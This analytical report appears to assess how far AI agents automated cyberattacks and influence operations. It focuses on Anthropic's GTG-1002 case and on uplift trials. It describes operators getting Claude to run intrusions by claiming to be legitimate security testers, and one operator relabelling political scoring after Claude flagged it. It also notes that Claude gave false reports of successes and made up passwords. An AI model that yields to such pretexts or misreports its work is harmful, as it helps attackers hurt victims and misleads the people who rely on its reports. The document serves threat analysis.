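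Some accounts have blurred the difference. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by saying that the group used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. MITRE's ATT&CK entry on the campaign lists data theft among the operations at about 30 organisations. The entry closely follows Anthropic's wording, so it doesn't independently confirm what happened.

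#### What Claude did and what people did

The operators had built a framework around Claude Code. A person entered a target and started the framework. Claude then split the attack into small technical tasks and passed them to other instances of Claude, which ran ready-made security tools and interpreted the results. The operators had told Claude they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. In the successful cases, Claude wrote code that exploited a weakness, worked out which stolen passwords opened which systems, and sorted the stolen data by its likely value to an intelligence service.

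People chose the targets and decided whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further into a network, and which data to take and keep. Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that Claude moved from surveying a target to testing its defences only after a person had reviewed the findings.

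These reviews could be short. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of data theft from a database, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

Claude's reports to the operators were unreliable. Some listed passwords that did not work, and others presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check the results carefully, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In its public announcement, Anthropic wrote that Claude "occasionally" made up passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were already public. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the models "frequently" made up information, including successes that had not happened. Neither gave a count, so it is unclear how often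 the reports were wrong.

#### How autonomous it was

The campaign is best classed as agents acting under direction, although the agents worked for hours at a time between instructions. Klein described it similarly to CyberScoop, as "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

The attackers' working hours support this reading. Klein said that the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which Anthropic used as evidence of who the attackers were. The agents could have kept running outside those hours, so they were probably waiting for somebody to approve the next stage or start a new one.

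Descriptions of the campaign differ on how autonomous it was. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes it in the headline as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which fits the evidence better. Three weeks later, Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees at the hearing, said the case showed complex attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-powered Anthropic hack is just the beginning* treats the case as the start of a new era but adds that people were monitoring the agents' work.

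### The dispute over Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's report on the campaign lacked indicators of compromise, which the best incident reports usually include, according to the article *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the report contained nothing defenders could act on.

The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* collects similar complaints. A security specialist who goes by djnn wanted to know which tools the attackers used, what they took, who was at risk and how a company could recognise an AI agent in its network. Djnn found little in the report that outsiders could verify.

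Klein replied through CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but had not wanted to make them public. Graham later told Congress that the recipients included other leading AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators for several newer cases.

Private sharing helped the organisations that received the indicators, but companies outside those agreements could not use them to check their own systems, and independent researchers could not use them to test Anthropic's account. Publishing the indicators would still not have settled how much of the campaign was automated, because an internet address in a victim's records can show that the attackers connected, but not whether a person or an agent issued the command.

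In comments quoted by CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks. But she said it was still unclear how often people had to intervene, where the model had made things up, and which tasks ordinary tools could have done as well. Anthropic has answered some of this by describing decision points and giving examples of working times, but it has not published the number of false reports or a breakdown of tasks.

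Beaumont also objected that the techniques were off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques. It reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The new part was the framework that connected the tools to Claude. The share of the work it automated doesn't establish whether it made the attackers more capable.

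Other critics doubted that the attackers could have got such good results from Claude. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when other users had so much trouble. But Anthropic's percentage is the share of the work that Claude did, not its success rate. Most of the break-ins failed, and some of Claude's reports were false. Later intrusion cases, including some that Google investigated, have also made it harder to argue that agents can't do this kind of work.

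Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does have political interests. Graham used his testimony to call for government testing of AI models and limits on China's access to advanced chips. Meta had interests too, since it had released models that anyone could download. These interests are a good reason to want more evidence, but they don't show that Anthropic's account is false.

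Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose maker was likely to catch them. She told CyberScoop that they might have wanted to be seen. Graham thought the group had probably picked Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent.

### What the 80 to 90% counts

Anthropic's staff have described the estimate in several ways.

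| Where it appears | Wording | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|
| Full report, on AI's part (Anthropic) | 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" | Hands-on work, without strategy |
| Full report, on people's part (Anthropic) | 10 to 20% of "total effort" | All the work, including strategy |
| Public announcement (Anthropic) | 80 to 90% of "the campaign" | The whole operation |
| Graham's written testimony (House Committee on Homeland Security) | 80 to 90% of "campaign tasks" | The number of tasks |
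| Graham's spoken testimony (House Committee on Homeland Security) | 80 to 90% of work "that previously required humans" | The labour of a human team |

There is no reason to expect all these quantities to fall between 80 and 90%, though they could. The number of tasks depends on how finely somebody divides the work. Checking 100 computers for one weakness could be one task or 100. The attackers designed their framework to split attacks into small pieces, so counting pieces would raise the AI's share.

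If the short reviews in Anthropic's two examples went with the short runs and the long reviews with the long runs, the operator supplied about 3 to 5% of the combined time. Claude's share measured in hours would then be 95% or more, which is higher than Anthropic's estimate. The examples may be unusual, or the estimate may include human work that the examples leave out, such as choosing targets. Model hours and human hours are also hard to compare, because the model may spend much of its time waiting for a scanning program to finish.

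The percentage of decisions made by AI can be almost any number, depending on what counts as a decision. For example, if Claude makes 1,000 small choices in an attack, such as which password to try next, and a person makes five choices about whether to continue, Claude has made 99.5% of the decisions. The person still made all the decisions that could have called off the attack.

Anthropic says it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. (The announcement first said "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day.) A person could not type several requests per second, so the pace is good evidence that software was running the attack between approvals.

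The pace is much weaker evidence of how long people worked. Claude's records may not include the time operators spent trying out passwords, reading stolen files or discussing what to do next. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term operations, and those teams may not have used Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. If the 80 to 90% figure covers only running the attacks, it excludes that work.

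Counting attack techniques does not measure autonomy either. Guru and colleagues gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. The group stood out because an agent linked the techniques together and chose what to do next, and ATT&CK has no category for that.

### How much faster an automated campaign runs

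Even an exact percentage of steps would not show how much time the attackers saved. Suppose an attack has ten steps and takes a person 100 hours, and AI takes over nine of the steps and does them ten times as fast. If the remaining step takes 10 hours, the whole attack now takes 19 hours, but if that step takes 90 hours, the attack still takes 91.

| | Every step takes 10 hours by hand | The step left to the person takes 60 hours |
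|---|---|---|
| Nine steps by hand | 90 hours | 40 hours |
| The same nine steps with AI | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| The step left to the person | 10 hours | 60 hours |
| New total | 19 hours | 64 hours |
| Speed-up | About 5.3 times | About 1.6 times |

In both columns, AI does 90% of the steps. The general formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1/((1−p)+p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that the automated steps took, and *s* is how many times faster they now run. The left-hand column has *p* = 0.9 and the right-hand column has *p* = 0.4, with *s* = 10 in both. Even if a faster model cut the time for the automated steps to zero, the overall speed-up would be only 10 times in the left-hand column and less than 1.7 times in the right-hand one.

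False reports reduce the gain further. If the person in the left-hand column spends ten extra hours checking the AI's results, the total rises from 19 to 29 hours and the speed-up falls to about 3.4 times.

Building the framework also takes time, but attackers can spread that time over many targets. If it took 600 hours, attacking a single target would take 619 hours in total, about six times as long as doing it by hand. Attacking 30 targets would take 1,170 hours instead of 3,000, making the attackers about 2.6 times as fast. They would start to save time with the eighth target. All of these hours are invented, but the example illustrates why a framework like GTG-1002's suits an actor with many targets.

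Graham gave Congress a preliminary estimate that Claude had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. This fits the top of Anthropic's 80–90% range if the percentage refers to human labour. If AI takes over 90% of a team's labour and the rest takes as long as before, one person can do the work of ten, compared with five at 80%. Anthropic has not published the calculation behind either estimate, so the ten-person figure can't confirm the percentage.

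### Autonomy and harm

In September 2026, Anthropic added two caveats about autonomy. One was that people had kept the decisions that mattered most to them and were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they had stolen.

A person can keep a decision and still hand a model most of the work behind it. The extortionist of August 2025 did this with ransom amounts, and the Changsha group did it with its target list. In both cases a person could still overrule the model, but the model strongly influenced the options.

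Anthropic also cautioned that autonomy and harm are separate. It wrote that several of the most serious break-ins in its report came from operations in which a person had directed every step. Automated operations can also do little harm, as with LKM's automated news sites, which were largely unread. The harm depends largely on what the attacker reaches and does with it, so a stolen database of patient records is just as damaging if someone copied it by hand.

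Autonomy can still increase the total harm, because it makes attacks cheaper without reducing the money they bring in. Suppose that one small company in twenty would pay a $10,000 ransom, so that an attack brings in $500 on average. An attack that takes $2,000 worth of a skilled person's time would lose money on average, but if agents cut the cost to $100, every such company becomes worth attacking. Anthropic expects this change to encourage more attacks, with less human attention to each.

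Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, made a similar prediction to the House Committee on Homeland Security. He expected small businesses to face the full-scale attacks that criminals and spies once reserved for more important targets. He also warned that hospitals, schools and food processing plants often rely on slow or manual defences, which leaves them less time to react to an attack that runs at machine speed.

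## Whether the tools gave attackers anything new

Automating a campaign can save its operators a lot of work without letting them do anything they couldn't do before. Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with AI and what the same actor would have achieved without it, given the same time, money, people and other tools.

Uplift, meaning what an actor gains from using a model, differs from use, novelty and harm. An actor may use a model every day and gain nothing, or even lose time checking false results. Actors can also gain a great deal from techniques that aren't novel. Harm depends on what happens to the victims.

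Researchers and AI companies use the word "uplift" inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. RAND, an American research organisation, counts any improvement in people's performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) focuses on how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and uses it to mean the improvement of one model version over another.

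In September 2026, Anthropic defined uplift as a boost in capability, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The company judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. Capability can increase without much added harm. For example, AI probably let LKM publish far more than its staff could have written, but the harm apparently stayed small.

### The comparison nobody can observe

Investigators of a real campaign, such as the 2026 hacktivist campaign, can see what the attacker did with AI but not what the same attacker would have achieved against the same organisations without it. The actor's earlier campaigns are an imperfect substitute, because the actor may have gained experience or found easier targets since. So are campaigns by other actors who work without AI, because those actors may differ in skill.

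Investigators also have to decide what "without AI" means. Suppose three companies offer equally good models. An actor who loses access to one can switch to another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model made no difference, even if losing all three would end the campaign. In 2025, OpenAI compared its models' help with what actors could have found in "multiple publicly available resources", which could include other companies' models.

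*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) separately estimates how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm each success causes. For example, suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and each attacks three times as often, but the newcomers are less skilled and the average chance of success halves. If the harm per success stays the same, total harm rises to 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 times its old level, even though the average attack is less effective. The paper's own estimates are forecasts by experts and by language models simulating experts, based on benchmark scores. Nobody has checked these forecasts against a world without AI.

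### Efficiency or a collapsed gap

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had found no new tactics in its hacking cases and no evidence that its models had given anyone novel offensive capabilities. It said the Chinese-language phishing group mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows": fewer language errors, quicker code for joining programs together and faster fixes when something failed. In February 2026 OpenAI still wrote that threat actors typically combined AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

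CyberScoop headlined its news report on the October cases "OpenAI: Threat actors use us to be efficient, not make new tools". That is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. The Russian-speaking developer and the phishing group were writing malware, so they were making new tools, though of a familiar kind.

Anthropic argued in September 2026 that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. It wrote that a hacktivist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator had each sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. In its view, states now differ from other actors more in intent than in sophistication.

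Anthropic's evidence on speed includes an intrusion that went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. On scale, Anthropic cites individual operators who handled dozens of victims at once. Depth is harder to measure, but Anthropic says AI can make sense of obscure systems whose owners had hoped they would confuse intruders. All of this evidence describes operations that used AI, so Anthropic's view of what the same people would have managed without it is a judgement.

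Some of those people were also experienced. GTG-50020 had a history of attacking hotel booking platforms, and one of the Changsha students had interned at a security company. States use AI too, so they may regain their lead. They also have advantages that nobody can get from a model, such as spies inside organisations and protection from arrest.

The two companies agree about the techniques. Anthropic wrote that the attacks in its report relied on stolen passwords, unpatched equipment and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely novel technique. A few of the attackers found flaws nobody had documented, including the hacktivist's WordPress flaw. But hackers have always looked for unknown flaws, so finding one isn't necessarily a new technique.

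OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether saving attackers labour counts as giving them a new capability. OpenAI asked whether an actor could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic asks how many people and how much time the work would have taken. A model may offer nothing new by OpenAI's test if a public manual already explains how to attack a certain kind of server, but somebody would still have to understand the manual and apply it to hundreds of servers.

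Saving labour is also different from gaining skill. An expert who hands routine work to an agent saves labour, while a beginner who completes an attack that was previously too difficult has gained skill, or at least the use of it. CyberScoop summarized Anthropic's report as saying that AI had removed the "skill advantage" of state hackers.

### A week instead of months

Suppose a lone actor uses AI agents to steal customer records from twenty companies in one week. Previously, a team of five needed twelve weeks with the same published methods, so the labor has fallen from 60 person-weeks to one.

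OpenAI's 2025 test and Anthropic's measures lead to different descriptions of the attack, and both are correct. By OpenAI's test, the actor has gained no novel capability because the methods were public, though a saving of 98% is hard to call incremental. By Anthropic's measures, the attack is twelve times as fast and one person now works on the scale of a team, but the depth is unchanged because the actor takes the same records.

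The amount of uplift depends on what this actor would have done without AI.

| Without AI, the actor would have | What AI changed |
|---|---|
| Hired the team | The actor saved wages and eleven weeks, and the same companies lost the same data |
| Worked alone for 60 weeks | The actor saved more than a year, in which many companies might have fixed their weaknesses |
| Attacked only one company | Nineteen more companies lost data |
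| Given up | The whole campaign happened because of AI |

An actor who would otherwise have hired the team fits OpenAI's account of efficiency, while one who would have given up fits Anthropic's account of a collapsed gap. The person working alone is harder to place, because speed can determine whether an attack is possible. If most companies install security fixes within a month, a plan that takes 60 weeks will fail against most of them, but one that takes a week may succeed. The framework that Google described in November 2026 relied on attacking recently fixed weaknesses before companies installed the fixes.

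Anyone claiming a "new capability" should therefore specify who it is new to. What the lone actor did in a week may greatly expand what that actor can do, even though it adds nothing to what hackers worldwide already know how to do.

### Trials with and without AI

Researchers can compare how people perform with and without AI by giving it to some and withholding it from others, but few have done this for cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It reports a randomised trial that RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had access to models such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants tried to complete three attack chains, each covering an attack from start to finish.

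On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI access among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

That result doesn't show that AI was useless. Suppose 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half of all 80 finished. The margin of error on the difference would be about 22 percentage points, so an observed gain of 18 points could reflect anything from a loss of 4 to a gain of 40. These group sizes are hypothetical, but dividing the trial's 157 participants by skill can't produce much larger groups.

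The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, a case study of novice learning, Schachner (2026) similarly concluded that an agent framework made it easier to get started by providing overview, structure and guidance.

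Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. A criminal using a model without such safeguards would have avoided this delay, so the trial may understate what a determined attacker could gain.

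Newer agents did far better on the same challenges. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and people intervened only when processes stalled.

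Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code can now complete such attacks. That is plausible, but they did not test it with a new group of novices. The target systems were also passive, with no defenders to notice the intruder. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on progress another model had left behind, so the runs weren't completely independent.

An AI agent was less successful against a different network. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a study in which 40 people, matched mainly on experience, spent eight hours testing the defences of a practice network, some with Claude Code and some with no language model. Claude Code was running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. When the same agent worked alone with the same testing budget, it failed to get a foothold on any internal machine. The model and the network both differed from RAND's,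 and either could explain the different outcome.

#### Understanding unfamiliar programs

Reverse engineering means working out what a finished program does without its original source code. Defenders use it to study malware, and attackers use it to look for weaknesses. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, had 24 novices and 24 experts each analyse two small programs. Each person could use a language model on one program, chosen at random, but not on the other. The researchers scored the participants' written explanations and divided the scores by the time taken.

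With AI, the novices' average rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute, an increase of about 98% based on the unrounded averages. The experts gained little, and some did worse because the model produced false reports of security flaws.

The evidence for the novices' gain is weaker than the 98% suggests. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would still turn up about 3% of the time. That meets the usual threshold of 5%, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.5% for new causal claims. Basque and colleagues also found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, and concluded that the novices had matched the experts. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

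In a follow-up, *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by setting a margin in advance. They gave the same two programs to nine models working alone and tested whether each scored within one point, out of seven, of the best human participants. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 did so on both programs, as did Kimi K3, which anyone can download. However, the two programs were small, and Doria and colleagues found that many larger ones would not fit into a model's working memory.

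#### Who gains most

RAND's trial and the reverse engineering study both suggest that novices gain more than experts, but data from the training company Hack The Box suggests the opposite. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a three-day hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with agents, while less-skilled teams had weaker results. This was not a randomised trial, and the teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways. Still, an experienced team is better able to notice when an agent is wrong, which could matter more over three days than in a short exercise.

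The evidence on how much AI helps defenders is also limited. Tariq, Singh and colleagues tested 58 people in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) and found that those with AI raised fewer false alarms about phishing and missed fewer intrusions. In a pilot in *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), eight PhD students repaired insecure code in an average of 13.8 minutes with AI and 15.6 without, but eight people are too few for a firm conclusion. AI help for defenders could cancel some of the attackers' gain, and an exercise with no defenders can't measure how much.

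Such trials are also becoming harder to run. *Cyborg evals*, a forum post, quotes a February 2026 survey of software developers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks from METR's study because they did not want to do them without AI. If those are the tasks on which AI helps most, the study will underestimate uplift. The post proposes comparing people who use current models with people who use the next generation. That would measure what each new model adds, but not how much AI adds in total.

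### Newer models or different definitions

Better models and agents explain part of the change between OpenAI's assessment in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026. RAND kept the challenges the same, and tasks that nearly everyone using a 2025 chatbot had failed took an agent less than an hour in 2026. But RAND both switched to newer models and replaced a person typing into a chatbot with an agent that ran its own commands, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

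In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) gave an AI assistant to 41 players in a 24-hour university hacking competition and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run. Poor instructions from the players were often a bigger obstacle than the model's reasoning, so removing the person helped. But every agent framework did badly with a weak model. The study had no group of players without AI, so it can't measure how much the assistant helped people.

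How far an attacker gets with a model also depends on how much computing power they can pay for. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks of up to 32 steps. Their performance rose steadily each time the researchers multiplied the computing power available during the attack, with no sign of levelling off. An actor with stolen API keys can therefore get further with the same model, because someone else pays for the computing power.

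Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as a new capability. Most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2026 report would still count as nothing new under OpenAI's 2025 standard, however fast they were. The phishing group OpenAI reported in 2025 had already gained some speed, which would count under Anthropic's standard. Better models can increase the measured gain, but the two companies could still disagree about whether a large enough gain in speed is a capability.

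The periods the companies described also overlap more than the two readings suggest. Anthropic published the case of the extortionist who used an agent inside victims' networks two months before OpenAI reported only incremental gains. The hackers in OpenAI's October cases mostly asked its models for text and code to use elsewhere, so the companies were describing different kinds of use as well as different periods.

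## Why claims of automation are hard to check

OpenAI and Anthropic could narrow their disagreement about uplift by comparing records, but outside readers have only a published summary, sometimes a list of indicators, and whatever victims, journalists and security companies discover on their own. Gaps in that material can make a campaign look more automated than it was, or hide automation that worked.

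### What happens outside the provider's service

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45, a North Korean hacking group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check sample attack code. Google concluded that this gave the group a stronger arsenal than it could practically have built without AI. The prompts are good evidence of automated research, since hardly anyone types thousands of similar requests by hand. But the arsenal is on APT45's computers, and the prompts can't show how much of it works against a real company.

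Investigators also can't always see what influence operators do with a model's output. Google found operators asking for articles, visual material and code, but had not identified any of the resulting material in public. The operators may have discarded it, or edited it until it no longer matched the model's output and published it where Google was not looking.

The provider isn't the only source of evidence. An agent's records show some of what happens on a victim's computer, and propaganda has to appear in public to have any effect. In its October 2026 report on "false front" operations, OpenAI described forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings that Russian operators had made with ChatGPT. According to Antoniuk, fact-checkers took up at least some of the false claims, and officials denied them. The fact-checkers could see that somebody had used the forgeries without access to ChatGPT's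 records. Espionage is harder for outsiders to observe, because a spy who copies a mailbox doesn't want its owner to find out.

### Operators who write for a boss or a customer

OpenAI called the Russian operation "Dark Clark". Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports covered the Social Research Center, the operation's front organisation in Latin America. They also gave information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026).

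A provider that reads such reports learns things a social network can't see, but it is relying on people who want to impress their boss. OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The scammers' earnings in Date Bait and the staff numbers in the "cyber special operations" reports have the same weakness. Criminals also boast, and one suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed that two companies the affiliate had broken into and extorted had also paid rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reports of security flaws. Anthropic reports this only as a claim.

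Investigators can still use boasts as leads. The Dark Clark operators wrote that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in Lima, Peru, from a fake education authority address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose memory divides Ukrainians and Poles. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It rated the operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level.

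A newspaper story can confirm that schools received a strange email, but it doesn't prove who sent it. Operators who claim other people's successes could have read about the email in the news. If they discussed it with ChatGPT before the first story appeared, though, they did not learn of it from the press. OpenAI was evidently satisfied that the operators were behind it, because it calls the email a "Russian fake" without qualification.

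The high rating is weak evidence of automation. In most cases, OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign content. Antoniuk writes that much of the center's published material seemed to be original research by its local employees.

### Several models in one operation

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat activity is "seldom limited to one platform", and many actors also use more than one model. The Chinese-language phishing group of 2025 used ChatGPT to research a system that would have run on DeepSeek.

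Even people who buy access to an AI model sometimes don't know which model they are using. Anthropic describes GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold what it called cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic logins. A criminal who bought this access could sincerely report having automated an attack with Claude, and Anthropic would have no record of the attack.

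When an actor divides the work among several companies' models, each company tends to underestimate how much of it AI did. If three models each do a third of the AI's work in a campaign, each provider sees only its own third and may assume that humans did the rest.

Companies can reduce this problem by comparing what they know, and attackers sometimes leave the missing records publicly accessible. BleepingComputer, a security news site, reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker had used Claude agents and the ARTEX framework against South Korean banks. According to Bot Mutiny, researchers found the attacker's open folders, which held Claude Code session histories and memory files. Such files may let an outsider read much of what the provider could read, and the same machine may also hold other models' records. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the attacker had used ARTEX, but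 this does not support any particular estimate of how much the agents did.

### Companies that report on their own products

A company reporting on the misuse of its own models may want to look vigilant or to show that its models are powerful, and it may also want the harm to look small. These motives could bias its account in different directions, so a reader can't tell from them alone whether the account exaggerates or understates what happened.

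OpenAI was both investigator and target in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). Accounts connected with one of the two groups it described had claimed that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data, which OpenAI called "entirely false". The other group had campaigned against American data centres, which OpenAI depends on. OpenAI acknowledged that this campaign had drawn on existing public concerns about energy prices, and it found no meaningful spread beyond the campaign's own activity. These findings make it less likely that the company was presenting ordinary opposition to data centres as foreign propaganda, because a company that wanted to discredit its opponents would have had reason to claim more.

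Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had found no malicious hacking activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and mentioned the safeguards that limit their use for harmful hacking. Anthropic sells these models, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. The finding also depends on how well Anthropic can detect misuse, which outsiders can't test.

The same report describes a simple way in which Claude's caution failed. Anthropic had reason to leave this out, so the account deserves more trust than a sentence praising the safeguards. At the Russian-backed radio station in the Central African Republic, an operator had Claude score the staff's articles against political criteria and recommend whom to fire. When Claude flagged the political weighting, the operator relabelled it in neutral terms and kept the scoring.

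Companies also choose which cases to publish, so their reports can't show how common automation is. But a single well-documented case of agents stealing a company's data while their operator was away would prove that agents can do this, even if the case was unusual.

### Names and details that stay private

Companies often have good reasons to withhold details of an attack. A hacked hospital may not want publicity, and a full description can teach others how to carry out the same attack. But without those details, readers can't check the company's account. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic published neither victims' names nor indicators of compromise.

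Leaving out the names of publications can also change how impressive an operation's success looks. "Bogus Bylines", the Iranian operation in OpenAI's October 2026 report, placed almost 100 articles in online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI did not identify the publications, but according to Bot Mutiny, Huo's report for the American broadcaster NPR named two of them, Middle East Monitor and the community section of the American site Daily Kos. Daily Kos staff do not review community posts before publication, according to a disclaimer on the site, which makes posting there much easier for a false journalist than getting an article past an editor.

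Outsiders can often recover part of what a company leaves out, which is the best reply to the complaint about secrecy, and NPR's reporting gives an example. The sham institute in OpenAI's August 2026 case was the International Burke Institute, whose website listed at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts. The Council reported that none of them had ever heard of it. This is independent evidence that the institute was deceptive, but it doesn't confirm anything about ChatGPT's role.

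A company may need to keep a security flaw secret only until the makers have fixed it and users have installed the fix, but it may have to keep victims' names secret for much longer. It can still publish how many victims there were and how it knows that the attacks succeeded.

### An exploit judged by its code

Google's clearest example of evidence from code is a zero-day exploit it reported in May 2026. Prominent criminal actors had worked together to plan a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, but an attacker would still have needed a valid login. Google worked with the vendor but did not name the tool.

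Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, but based on the exploits themselves, it had "high confidence" that a model had helped them find the flaw and write the code that exploited it. The script had a textbook layout, detailed help menus and many explanatory notes. It also included an invented severity score. Security specialists normally score flaws after someone reports them, and nobody had reported this one.

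These traits are evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Suppose investigators collect 1,000 attack scripts, half of them written by AI, and invented scores appear in 20% of the AI scripts and 1% of the human ones. Then 100 AI scripts and five human scripts would contain an invented score, so a script with one would have about a 95% chance of being AI-written.

The same traits are almost no help in determining whether a script was used. If attackers had run 300 of the 1,000 scripts against real victims, and AI-written scripts were as likely to be used as the others, the chance that a particular script had been used would be 30% both before and after investigators noticed the invented score. These numbers are made up, but the reasoning holds for any trait that is equally common in used and unused code. To find out whether a script was used, investigators need a victim's records,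 the attacker's server or some other trace of the script running.

Google's evidence that a model wrote the script is also stronger than its evidence that a model found the flaw. The flaw was a logic error, in which the developer had assumed the program could trust something it should have checked. Google argued that advanced models are good at spotting such errors, while common automated tools mainly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. But human reviewers find logic errors too, and a person could have found this one and then asked a model to write the script. That would have left the same notes and invented score. Google may have had other evidence about the discovery, but the traits it published don't rule out this possibility.

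Google's summary says a threat actor was "using" the exploit, but the next sentence says the actor "planned to use it" and that Google's discovery may have prevented its use. Based on the published evidence, the exploit is therefore at level 3 (assembled).

### Malware that calls a model

Malware that calls a model while it runs provides stronger evidence of AI use than coding style does. An analyst who takes the malware apart can find the instructions it sends to the model and identify which model it uses.

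PROMPTSPY, first identified by the Slovak security company ESET, secretly controls Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the phone's screen, and Gemini returns a tap or swipe, which the program carries out. Google thinks PROMPTSPY's developers designed it for many kinds of task, because the goal is separate from the program's fixed instructions. This is a strong form of automation, because nobody has to steer the phone. But Google's account describes what the program can do and mentions no victims. Google disabled the threat actor's assets and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

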